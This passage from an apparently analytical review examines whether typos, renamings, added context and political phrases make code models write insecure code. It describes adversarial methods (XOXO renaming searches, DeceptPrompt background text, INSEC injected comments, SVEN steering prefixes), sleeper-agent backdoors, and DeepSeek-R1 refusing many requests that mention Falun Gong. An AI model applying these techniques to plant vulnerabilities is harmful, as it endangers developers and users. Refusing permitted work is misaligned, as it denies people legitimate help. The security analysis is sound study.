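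### Prediction, causes and planning

Even an accurate probe would only show that a hidden state predicts the outcome. The state may contain a plan for the program, or it may contain information about the task from which the probe itself computes the likely result. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises this problem for planning research in general, and adds that several such explanations can be true at once.

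An experimenter can test whether a hidden state affects what the model writes by changing that state and observing the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this for rhyming couplets by replacing a hidden state with the one from a run aimed at a different rhyme. It treats the original state as an active part of the planning only if the line then switches to the other rhyme. The equivalent test for code would be to run the edited archive prompt, insert the hidden state from the original prompt, and see whether the missing path check comes back.

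Evidence on how far ahead models plan is mixed. In *ParaScopes* (2025), the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break carried about as much information about the coming text as seeing its next five to ten tokens would give. The evidence for longer outlines was weak, and the model seemed to form or revise its plan at each new paragraph. Ten tokens would cover one owner check in the invoicing application, but not the design of its eleven pages.

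How far ahead a model plans may depend on the task, however. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained to produce sentences from an artificial grammar and models trained to find routes through a network of points. The sentence models mostly encoded the next few tokens. In the route models, the internal state before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which is consistent with planning several steps ahead. Designing an application seems closer to finding a route than to continuing a sentence, but neither experiment included code.

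If a model writes out its reasoning before its code, a small edit may change much of the code even without a hidden plan. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models choose their output as they generate it, perhaps unless they have something like a private chain of reasoning. If the written reasoning includes "this is only a demo, so keep authentication minimal", that sentence is part of the input for every page of the application. An edit that makes such a sentence more likely could therefore give five otherwise separate omissions a shared cause. Reasoning may also help the model recognise a typo and ignore it, so it could either increase or reduce the effect of a small edit.

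### Steering many kinds of flaw at once

More direct evidence for a shared cause comes from methods that deliberately make generated code more or less secure. He and Vechev built one called SVEN, which places a learned prefix before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prefix is a short sequence of vectors supplied directly as hidden states. They trained one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code, using 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix.

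The training pushed the model towards the secure or the vulnerable version of the code that the fix had changed. It penalised any departure from the model's usual probabilities in the rest of each function, so that the code would keep working. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without steering. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%.

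He and Vechev trained SVEN on nine CWEs in a single run, from SQL injection to out-of-bounds writes, and report that it also worked on some vulnerability types that were not in the training data. This suggests that the model's decisions about different flaws have something in common that one input can influence.

It doesn't follow that a typo could do the same. The prefix adds about 2.7 million adjustable numbers, or about 0.1% of the model's parameters, so it could easily hold nine separate adjustments. Its vectors also need not correspond to any text a person could type. And because each test scenario targeted one CWE, the results don't show how often several flaws occur in the same program.

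Newer methods look for a simpler common factor. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a single direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to secure coding. In its example, hidden states point along this direction at tokens of a secure function and against it at tokens of an insecure one. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) finds directions in the weights instead. It trains one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then subtracts the original weights from each. If a model has one general security dimension, a prompt edit that moved the model slightly towards insecurity would affect many decisions together.

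An edit that pushes several choices in the same direction still has less effect than one that changes a single decision controlling them all. Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to the log-odds of each of the five omissions in the earlier example. Each rate rises from 10% to 10.9%, but the model still makes five separate choices, so all five omissions occur together in about 1.6 of every 100,000 outputs, up from 1. With greedy decoding, the edit would produce all five together only if each choice was already close to balanced.

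Someone can also deliberately train a shared cause into a model. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger, which can look harmless, appears in the input. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, and some training against it taught models to recognise the trigger better. He and Vechev mention earlier attacks on code models in which poisoned training made insecure cryptographic settings more likely.

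In a model deliberately trained to respond to a trigger, a short input can cause a large change in behaviour because training has already stored that behaviour in the weights. For example, if a developer trained a model to leave out authorization whenever a certain word appears, a one-word edit would produce a structural flaw. Because the training would be the cause, such cases are very limited evidence about models that nobody has tampered with.

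### Forcing one program or reaching any of a kind

Another objection to the idea that small edits can cause large flaws is that dictating a long output should take a long input. This seems reasonable, and some experiments support it.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tried to force a small, 70-million-parameter model to produce exact sequences of tokens. He gave it a random text of 40 tokens and replaced tokens at the start, trying the entire vocabulary at each position. To succeed half the time, he had to replace about 12 tokens to force one chosen token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. Averaged over these experiments, he needed about eight input tokens for each output token.

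Fort could control far more of the output when he altered the model's internal activations directly. By changing the activations of a single input token, he could dictate about 24 output tokens in the same model and over 100 in a larger one. Someone who can only type text can't do this, and Fort concludes that restricting inputs to a fixed vocabulary is itself a strong defence.

Sternfeld and colleagues obtained the 61-token archive function without its path check by changing one character in the prompt. At Fort's rate of eight replaced prompt tokens per output token, dictating that function would take nearly 500 replacements, almost five times the length of the prompt. The results are compatible because Fort chose his targets at random, including sequences to which the model assigned extremely low probability. Nobody had chosen the archive function in advance, and it was already a plausible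 output for the model.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much the choice of target matters. They searched for up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. They succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models they tested when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%.

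These are minimum figures, since a failed search does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt was enough to produce some of the least likely tokens, so an improbable output can still be reachable. Bhargava and colleagues controlled only one output token and left longer outputs to future work. But if that token is a turning point, controlling it may be enough, because the model writes the rest.

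Counting in bits makes the difference between an exact program and a class of programs clearer. Selecting an outcome that has probability $p$ takes

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Choosing among the roughly 30,600 single-letter substitutions in a 600-character prompt provides just under 15 bits, and two substitutions provide almost 29.

| Target | Bits needed |
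|---|---|
| Any application without a working login, if 10% of outputs are like that | 3.3 |
| Any application with five independent omissions at 10% each | 16.6 |
| One exact program of 100 tokens, at probability 0.9 per token | 15 |
| One exact program of 1,000 tokens, at probability 0.9 per token | 152 |

An exact program gets harder to elicit with every token, even if the model assigns each one a high probability. The difficulty of eliciting any program from a class depends only on how often the model would produce one. An attacker therefore can't expect a few changed letters to produce a specific thousand-token program, but would find it much easier to get any application without a login. Most large flaws that matter in practice are classes of this kind, since many different programs can fail to check who is visiting.

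The same arithmetic weakens the sceptic's figure of one in 100,000 as an argument that no small edit can cause all five independent omissions. If every edit acted like a fresh draw from the model, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of the 30,600 single-letter edits causes all five. We would also expect about 4,600 of the more than 460 million pairs of substitutions to do so. An ordinary typo would still rarely have this effect. The assumption of fresh draws is generous, because many edits to the same prompt leave the model's main choices unchanged. A real search could therefore try far more edits than these figures suggest and still find nothing.

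## Testing ordinary edits: typos, replaced words and added context

Sternfeld and colleagues ran this kind of search, but with about 2,000 edits per prompt instead of tens of thousands. They chose the edits at random rather than looking for harmful ones, so their results give some indication of how careless typing affects the security of short functions.

### Eighteen changes to every token

Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 separate edits to each token of each prompt. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for one of the ten tokens with the most similar representations in the model. This produced roughly 730,000 edited prompts across three models. Real typing errors are probably milder, since people tend to hit a neighbouring key or swap two letters.

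The prompts came from CWEval, a benchmark with 108 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task asks for one function and has two tests that run the code. One checks whether the function works, and the other checks for one particular weakness. Both are necessary because a function that does nothing is hard to exploit but fails the task.

The unedited prompts gave these results. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that worked and were secure:

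| Language | CodeLlama (70B) | DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) | gpt-oss (120B) | Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 | 41.9 / 32.3 | 22.6 / 12.9 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 | 76.2 / 47.6 | 52.4 / 14.3 |
| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 | 21.1 / 10.5 | 26.3 / 21.1 |
| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 | 47.8 / 30.4 | 65.2 / 43.5 |
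| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 80.0 / 56.0 | 76.0 / 44.0 |

The first three models are the main experiment, and the last two are a later check.

An edit can make code insecure only if the code was secure before the edit. By these rates, CodeLlama wrote secure code on about 25 of the 108 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder on 31 and Qwen3-Coder on 49. CodeLlama wrote secure C code for only two functions, so any findings on harmful edits for that model and language come from those two.

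Earlier models would have given edits even fewer chances to turn secure code vulnerable. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot two tasks very similar to those for which Sternfeld and colleagues printed flips. Copilot suggested seven different programs for unpacking an archive in Python and 21 for listing a user's directory in C. All 28 were already vulnerable, so no typo could have flipped them from secure to vulnerable. As models improve, more of their programs are secure to begin with, which leaves more that an edit could make vulnerable, even if this becomes harder to do to each one.

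### How many edits changed the result

Sternfeld and colleagues mainly count a task as affected if at least ten edits changed its result. A 120-token prompt receives 2,160 random edits, so its task can count as affected even if about 99.5% of them made no difference.

The main experiment used greedy decoding and, as a null edit, ran each original prompt three times unchanged. The researchers report that the verdict varied between runs in only two of the 324 combinations of model and task, but their pass rates suggest a few more. For example, a pass rate of 38.7% on 25 Python tasks does not correspond to a whole number of tasks, but it matches 29 passes in 75 runs. Eight of the 15 combinations of model and language in the main experiment have a pass rate like this, which would mean that the verdict varied in at least eight combinations of model and task.

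Three runs per task are too few to rule out noise at the ten-edit threshold. If every task's verdict changed by chance 0.5% of the time, about five of the 324 combinations would vary within three runs, which is close to what the researchers saw. They also tried a threshold of 50 edits, or 2.3% of the total. This threshold is much safer, because noise at that rate would have produced about 22 varying combinations, far more than they saw. Fewer tasks reached the higher threshold on security alone. Noise is still unlikely to explain most of the flips, because they were concentrated at a few positions in each prompt, whereas random errors would be spread evenly.

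A single average would hide how the languages differed. In Python, edits affected many tasks, but only a small share of the edits to each task had an effect. Python had the most affected tasks when one effective edit was enough to count a task as affected, and the fewest when the threshold was 50. In Go, edits affected few tasks, but a large share of the edits to those tasks had an effect. Of the three main models, Qwen3-Coder was the most robust.

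Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that edits do more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. They compare how often edits did harm on tasks where the original program passed with how often edits helped on tasks where it failed. Since about twice as many tasks failed as passed, random edits could have repaired more programs in total than they broke, provided the harm rate was less than double the improvement rate. Their harm score also requires code to both work and be secure, so it includes edits after which the program stopped working. They separately count edits that changed the security result but not functionality.

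One of the improvements came from a Python task that builds a web address from a user ID. Qwen3-Coder normally returned an address without checking the ID. Most edits that garbled either mention of "user ID" in the description, or either copy of the sample ID, led the model to add a check that the ID contains only letters and digits. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on habits from its training data when an important part of the prompt becomes unreadable. That may be right, but the same habits would also have to produce less checking in the cases where edits made the code less secure.

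The type of edit mattered little. Three random letters, one random letter and a similar token all had about the same effect. Position mattered more, with the share of harmful edits rising over the first third of the prompt, peaking in the middle and falling towards the end. It is hard to tell whether position itself is responsible, because these prompts have similar layouts and the middle often contains the conditions and worked examples. At most positions, only a few of the 18 edits had any effect, so knowing which word a developer mistyped would rarely be enough to predict the result.

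### The repeat with random sampling

Greedy decoding can exaggerate small shifts in probability, so a repeat at temperature 0.8 is a useful check. Sternfeld and colleagues sampled ten programs from each original and edited prompt, and counted an edit only if the pass rate changed significantly after correcting for the number of edits. In every combination of model and language, a fair share of tasks had edits that met this standard, and the overall results were similar to those under greedy decoding.

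The correction for multiple comparisons is strict. Qwen3-Coder's Python tasks alone involve about 45,000 comparisons. If each one compares ten programs with ten others, even a complete switch from ten passes to none has a p-value of about 0.00001, and such switches would count as significant only if at least ten edits produced one. The edits that passed the correction must therefore have changed the model's probabilities substantially. Going from nine passes in ten to one in ten requires a shift of 4.4 in log-odds, far more than it takes to flip a nearly balanced choice.

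So some small edits have a large effect, and not all the flips happen where either outcome was already likely. However, some of these edits may have changed what the prompt asked for, as edits to worked examples can. A lower pass rate can again mean that the code is broken rather than vulnerable.

The researchers also tested two more models, using only the character edits. The results for gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, were broadly similar to those for the main three, which counts against the idea that reasoning makes a model robust to typos. Edits tended to affect gpt-oss-120B more than they affected Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 3 billion parameters. But the smaller model wrote fewer secure programs in most languages, so edits had fewer secure programs to make insecure. The researchers say this partly explains why they found few security-only changes for it.

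All of these results concern flaws that fit in one function. Sternfeld and colleagues list flaws such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting (letting a visitor plant a script in a page that others view), path traversal, weak encryption and unsafe file permissions. None of the results concerns which users can open a page or see a record, so hundreds of thousands of edits have produced no evidence either way about application-wide vulnerabilities.

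### Rewording and missing phrases

Before this experiment, studies of typos in coding prompts mostly tested whether the code still worked. Sternfeld and colleagues cite NLPerturbator, in which Chen and colleagues collected 18 kinds of rewording from a survey of practitioners and found that performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell by up to 21.2%. *Code Roulette* (2025) compared the code itself by measuring how similar the programs' syntax trees were. For all four models tested, similarity dropped quickly as typos accumulated, but more slowly with synonyms and paraphrases. As with token counts, a large drop in similarity doesn't necessarily mean that security changed.

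Rewording a prompt can affect code security when a learned prefix steers the model. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* tests SVEN, which uses this method. With the secure prefix, the model wrote secure code 93.7% of the time. Rewriting the prompts in a student's style lowered this by 9%, and inverting security cues in comments lowered it by 13 percentage points. With the vulnerable prefix, the same changes often made the code more secure. The rewording seems to have weakened the steering in both directions rather than pushed the model towards insecure code.

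In *Discrete prompt optimization using genetic algorithm for secure Python code generation*, Tony, Pintor and colleagues searched for prompt wordings that improve security. Their program repeatedly altered prompts and kept the variants that led to the fewest weaknesses across 36 coding tasks. Paraphrasing prompts, or translating them into another language and back, added little security content. Adding rewrites aimed specifically at security reduced the weaknesses much further. The best prompts worked best on the model used to find them. Harmful wordings may be just as specific to one model, but the researchers did not search for any.

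*The Language of Security* is the most systematic test of removing phrases from prompts, which is a larger edit than a typo. The researchers took 150 prompts and deleted one grammatical unit at a time, from a single adverb to a whole clause, which gave 4,320 variants per programming language. Three open models then wrote code in C, Java and Python, and the researchers checked it for vulnerabilities with CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it).

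Overall vulnerability rates changed modestly. In Python, they rose from 41% to 45% for Qwen 2.5, from 38% to 45% for Phi-4 and from 37% to 39% for Athene, according to the paper's results table, although its text says they fell. The paper reports much larger differences by position, with far higher vulnerability rates, in some cases 100%, when deletions came from later sentences of the Python prompts.

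These position effects may come from differences between the prompts. Only a prompt with at least six sentences can lose a phrase from its sixth, and long prompts may describe riskier programs in the first place. The study can't separate the two explanations because it compared the variants with one another instead of comparing each with its own original. The overall rise in Python has a similar problem, since a long prompt counts once among the originals but many times among the variants. Deleting a clause can also change the request.

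### Context that should make no difference

People also add things to prompts, such as who they are or what the code is for. In one of the earliest tests of added context, Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for code to check whether a user of a web application is a moderator. Of its 22 suggestions, 11 contained hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the program. When they added a few variables to the prompt that load the database credentials from the environment, which is the recommended practice, only one of 22 suggestions had the flaw.

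If the suggestions were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 650 experiments. They were not quite independent, because duplicates did not count. The added lines also explain part of the difference directly, since a program that already has its credentials doesn't need to invent any. Pearce and colleagues offer the broader explanation that good code tends to appear next to other good code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by varying whether the neighbouring code is secure, but changing whole neighbouring programs is far more than a small edit.

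Adding context irrelevant to the task is a better test. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether code becomes more or less secure when the prompt mentions an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power. It used nine Python tasks, eight industries and seven models from 2024 and 2025, although one model returned no code. Each prompt was run five times at temperature 0.7.

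The cleanest comparison changed only the vocabulary, such as replacing "database" with "patient DB". Two static analysers flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 13.2% of those from prompts with industry terms, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate was 11.4% for prompts with a full industry scenario, but many of these prompts also changed the function's inputs or its task. None of the eight industries differed significantly from the neutral prompts. Scenarios about e-commerce and online education, added as a placebo, had about the same rate as the critical industries.

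This is decent evidence against a large average effect, but it is much less informative about individual flips. All the flagged programs came from three of the nine tasks. On one of those, the analysers flagged every program from the neutral prompt, so the rate could not rise. For a single industry, the study could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. The analysers also missed some flaws. The researchers read 90 programs from the six tasks with no alarms and judged 24 to be vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that should have prevented cross-site scripting.

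Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, varied the description of the developer instead. They used 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience, and collected over 35,000 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120B. Traces of the descriptions appeared in up to 70% of the models' written reasoning. Correctness also varied with the descriptions, falling by 1.54 percentage points on average for Gemini and rising for gpt-oss. Security showed no systematic pattern, but the tasks were competitive programming puzzles, and code that only computes an answer from a list of numbers has few opportunities to mishandle a password or a file path.

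### Political phrases and DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a more striking effect of irrelevant context. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They tested 121 versions of the prompt on 50 coding tasks, with five runs of each. A judge model, which had agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a small sample, graded the code.

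Of the programs generated without any added phrase, 19% were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt included "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The phrase doesn't change the coding task, so this is a fair test of a small edit, if the difference is real.

Fifty tasks and five runs give only 250 responses per version. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a standard test for two proportions gives

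$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.19}{\sqrt{0.231 \times 0.769 \times \frac{2}{250}}} \approx 2.2$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The corresponding p-value is about 0.03, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if this were the only phrase tested.

But there were 120 phrases to compare with the baseline. Even if none had an effect, about two would be expected to look at least this harmful. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by 120, which lowers it to about 0.0004. To pass, the Tibet phrase would have needed a vulnerability rate of about 33%. If the baseline were known exactly, the p-value would fall to about 0.001, still above the threshold. A test that compares the same tasks with and without the phrase might be more sensitive, but it requires results for each task, and CrowdStrike gives only overall rates.

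CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. It doesn't report the test, the p-values or any correction for multiple comparisons. The claim could still be correct, because the researchers may have pooled the results for different phrases. Their lists produce exactly 121 versions of the prompt if the 13 named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 options for the setting each appeared with all nine options for the place or group. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions and 3,000 responses. Comparing those with the 3,000 responses to prompts that mention no place or group would reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points.

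Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published by Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking its example because it gave a vulnerability rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* led with a different figure from CrowdStrike's tests, nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. The two figures are hard to compare because the second may count flaws instead of vulnerable programs. The effect could still be real even if CrowdStrike reported its results selectively, but the most extreme of 120 results nearly always overstates the true effect.

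Refusals also complicate the comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong. That would leave fewer than 140 programs out of 250, and the tasks it accepted may differ from those it refused.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempted replication that tested two of the most prominent phrases against a control. gersonkroiz used a judge model to assess 20 tasks, each run five times, and a static analyser to assess 282 samples from an existing benchmark. Neither test showed a noticeable difference.

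This failure to find the effect is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 responses per phrase would detect the difference less than a third of the time, and one with 282 would detect it about two-thirds of the time. In one of the tests that used a judge model, the judge rated about 85% of the programs vulnerable when the prompt had no political phrase, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledges a lack of security expertise and warns that the approach may have caused the failure.

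### An application that anyone could open

The CrowdStrike study also contains the closest published case to a small edit causing a large vulnerability. In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked, and it had a sign-up form, a user database, proper password hashing and an administration panel. But it had no sessions or authentication, so anyone could open every page, including the panel with the users' data.

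This is clearly a structural flaw, because no ten-token change could fix it and keep the application working. In the invoicing example, creating sessions and turning away strangers took 45 tokens in three places, and this application would also need a way to tell administrators from other members.

The evidence that a small edit caused the flaw is much weaker. The prompt combined many of the phrases that had seemed harmful in the first study. For comparison, the researchers asked for a football fan club's website and reported that its flaws were not nearly as severe. But the two requests may have implied different features, amounts of personal data or levels of detail, any of which could affect how the model handles logins. A controlled comparison would use the same description of a community website and change only the community's name.

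CrowdStrike also doesn't say exactly how many times it ran the Uyghur prompt, only that it did so "multiple times" and found severe vulnerabilities every time. Nor does it say how often authentication was missing, or how often the football site lacked it. In 35% of the Uyghur applications, the password hashing was insecure or absent. The application described in detail had no authentication but hashed its passwords properly, so the model can evidently omit one protection and keep another. A general tendency towards insecure code may have contributed, but it did not determine every security choice.

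CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that these associations affected its code. If so, the phrases' effect depends on how DeepSeek trained this model, and the same prompt might not have that effect on another model. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but published their vulnerability rates only for prompts without the added phrases.

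The newest models tested in these experiments date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the typo experiment or the CrowdStrike study on a model released in 2026.

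## Searching for the most harmful edit

Sternfeld and colleagues' random edits give some idea of how often careless typing changes a program's security, but not of what an attacker could achieve. Suppose one edit in 10,000 makes a model leave out a login. A random sample of 2,000 edits, about as many as they tried on each prompt, would miss every such edit 82% of the time. An attacker needs to find only one and can keep searching. To control the result, the attacker must also choose the flaw in advance, and random edits aren't selected to produce a particular flaw.

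A search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. The attacker runs the model on a batch of candidate edits and scores each by how close the generated code comes to the harmful result. She keeps the highest-scoring edits, alters them slightly and repeats the process until one succeeds or her budget runs out.

The success of the search depends largely on how candidate edits are scored. A score of only "secure" or "vulnerable" gives an attacker little guidance, because nearly all early candidates leave the code secure and so score the same. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can also detect partial progress. If an edit raises the probability of an insecure choice from 2% to 6%, the model still writes the secure version under greedy decoding, but the attacker knows the edit is worth developing.

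Published searches also have different goals. In an any-flaw search, the attacker accepts whatever vulnerability turns up first. This can show that harmful edits exist, but not that the attacker can control which vulnerability they cause. In a chosen-flaw search, the attacker picks the vulnerability beforehand, so the success rate measures that control. Neither kind of search measures how often small edits cause vulnerabilities, because both select unusual edits.

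### Renaming variables until a flaw appears

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for edits that cause any kind of flaw in the generated code. Coding assistants automatically add code from the rest of a project to a developer's request. The attacker is a contributor who can change that code, but only by renaming things such as variables, parameters and functions, so the program runs exactly as before.

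The researchers used the 25 Python tasks of CWEval, the benchmark from the typo experiment, and placed three other solved tasks in each prompt as context. Their search first tries single renamings. If none succeeds, it combines the ones that most reduced the model's confidence in its own output. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the tokens in the code that the model writes:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\ln P(\text{code} \mid \text{input})}{\text{number of tokens in the code}}$$

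The search is based on the assumptions that correct answers tend to come with high confidence and that two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further when combined. The confidence score doesn't measure security, so it can't steer the search towards a particular flaw. The necessary probabilities are available for GPT 4.1 but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so renamings for Claude were tried without guidance.

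An attack succeeded if the model wrote working, secure code before the renaming and working, vulnerable code after it. The average success rate across eight models was 52.26%, and the flaws covered 17 CWEs. These rates are based on few tasks, because each model had solved only 9 to 13 of the 25 securely before the renaming. The attack succeeded on six of 12 tasks for GPT 4.1 (50%) and four of 10 for Claude (40%).

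The successful edits were small. For GPT 4.1 and Claude, they changed one name, in fewer than two places on average. Finding them took an average of about 4,100 queries per task for GPT 4.1 and 4,700 for Claude. On simpler programming puzzles, where an edit counted as successful if the code failed any functional test, the averages for these two models ranged from 75 to 233 queries.

Guiding the search with the confidence score raised the success rate by two to seven percentage points on four open models, but the unguided search did slightly better on DeepSeek Coder 33B. Most of the success therefore seems to come from trying thousands of renamings.

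A search that stops at its first success is also very prone to false positives. Štorek and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they note that this doesn't make Claude fully deterministic. If the unchanged prompt yielded vulnerable code once in 10,000 runs, 4,690 runs would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false success. The paper does not report null edits for these tasks.

The problem is worse in their test at temperature 1. The success rate for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most robust model at temperature 0, rose from around a quarter to 83%, with an average of 1,456 queries. They conclude that random sampling makes the attack easier. But if only 0.2% of the model's ordinary outputs on a task were vulnerable, running the original prompt 1,456 times would produce at least one vulnerable output about 95% of the time. The test therefore can't separate the effect of renaming from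 that of repeated sampling.

### The size of the flaws from renaming

The researchers printed three pairs of programs from before and after a renaming, so it is possible to estimate the repair sizes. In one task, a function should redirect visitors only to a given domain or its subdomains. After the attacker renamed a parameter in an unrelated function, GPT 4.1 wrote a check that only compares the last letters of the address:

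```python
# also accepts attackerswebsiteexample.com for example.com
parsed.hostname.lower().endswith(domain.lower())

# repaired
('.' + parsed.hostname.lower()).endswith('.' + domain.lower())
```

The repair adds six tokens. The other two are about as short:

| Flaw after the renaming | Model | Smallest repair found |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to a lookalike domain | GPT 4.1 | 6 tokens |
| Line breaks allowed in an HTTP header | GPT 4.1 | 8 tokens |
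| Username placed in a web page without escaping | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 7 tokens |

All three flaws are local, in that a reviewer could spot them without knowing what the application's users are allowed to do, although Štorek and colleagues describe some of their results as logical vulnerabilities. The redirect comes closest to a logic flaw because it breaks a rule stated in the function's description.

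In the header example, GPT 4.1's original program checked that the content was text, that the header was a dictionary, and that the content had no line breaks. After the renaming, all three checks were missing, a difference of 33 tokens. Only the last check mattered for this vulnerability, but the loss of all three fits the idea that one shift in the model can cause several omissions. This is weak evidence for a general pattern, since it is a single example that the researchers chose to publish.

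They also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot, in a web application built with the Python framework Django. The attacker renamed the variable `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. When a developer then asked for a search page, Copilot wrote code that pasted the visitor's text into an SQL query instead of using Django's built-in protection, as it had before the change. The result held over several sessions at Copilot's temperature of 0.1. GitHub fixed this case after the researchers reported it.

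This renaming may not have been as neutral as the benchmark ones. The old name reads like an on/off setting. If the project had set it to false, the name and value together came close to an instruction not to write raw SQL. The new name makes that instruction less clear, so the renaming would have removed a security cue. If the value was true, the old name encouraged raw SQL more than the new one does, which makes the flip harder to explain.

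The flip counts either way, because the developer's request stayed the same and raw SQL can be written safely. But it is poor evidence that an arbitrary new name can have such an effect. The redirect example is better evidence, since the parameter changed from `results` to `adapter_mode` and neither name relates to security.

### Choosing the flaw first

In *DeceptPrompt*, Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023) ran an early search for prompt edits that produce a chosen flaw. They collected 40 C and Python tasks, covering 25 CWEs, for which the open model CodeLlama-7B had written code without that flaw. They then added the flaw to the code by hand and used the result as the search's target.

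The permitted edit was to add a passage of harmless-looking background text, normally ten sentences long, before or after the request. The search kept 100 versions of this passage. Over 150 rounds, it exchanged sentences between them, replaced words with synonyms that had scored well, and occasionally had ChatGPT rephrase a version. The score was based on the probability the model assigned to the target program, with separate terms for the flawed part and the rest, so that the code would keep working. The search requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

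Wu and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least one of five runs produced working code with the chosen flaw. They succeeded on 25 of the 40 tasks with CodeLlama and on 16 to 20 with the other three models. Without the added text, those three models had produced the flaw on four to nine tasks. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 50%, but the rates in its results table imply about 38 percentage points.

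Ten sentences is a large edit when the request is only a sentence or two. With six sentences, the attack's success rate on CodeLlama fell from 62.5% to 55%, and with three it fell to 35%. This is some of the most direct evidence that an attacker has less control as the edit shrinks, although even three sentences are far more than a typo.

The verdicts should also be read with some caution, because the researchers relied on text patterns and manual reading instead of running tests. One printed success is a C function that supposedly still works but contains `arr.length`, which is invalid for a C array. The target program for this example is also doubtful. The researchers removed its check for negative array indexes, but the remaining comparison with `sizeof` makes C treat a negative index as a huge positive number, which the function still rejects.

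To build the targets, they deleted code in six cases, changed it in 32 and added it in two. Their printed examples of successes include a safe input function replaced by an unsafe one and a database query that no longer separates data from commands. Each would take fewer than ten tokens to repair, so these flaws are also local.

Two failures are more informative because the flaws themselves were tiny. In one, the target freed a block of memory where it shouldn't have, and deleting the extra call fixes this with a five-token edit. In the other, it freed the memory before printing its contents instead of afterwards, and moving the call takes ten tokens. Wu and colleagues explain that the added text couldn't override the requests, which had spelled out the steps and, in one case, their order.

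A flaw of any size can therefore be hard to produce because it conflicts with the request. If the same holds for larger programs, an attacker would have more trouble removing an authorization scheme that the prompt describes in detail than one the prompt leaves to the model.

### One comment for a whole class of flaws

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents INSEC, an attack that targets a type of flaw rather than an exact program. The attacker prepares one short comment for a CWE, and a malicious editor extension inserts it above the line the model is about to complete, using the same comment for every request, whatever the developer is writing.

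INSEC works without access to the model's probabilities. It checks whether each completion is vulnerable and scores a comment by the share of vulnerable completions across a set of training tasks. The search replaces random tokens in the best comments, scores the new versions, and then selects the comment that performs best on separate validation tasks.

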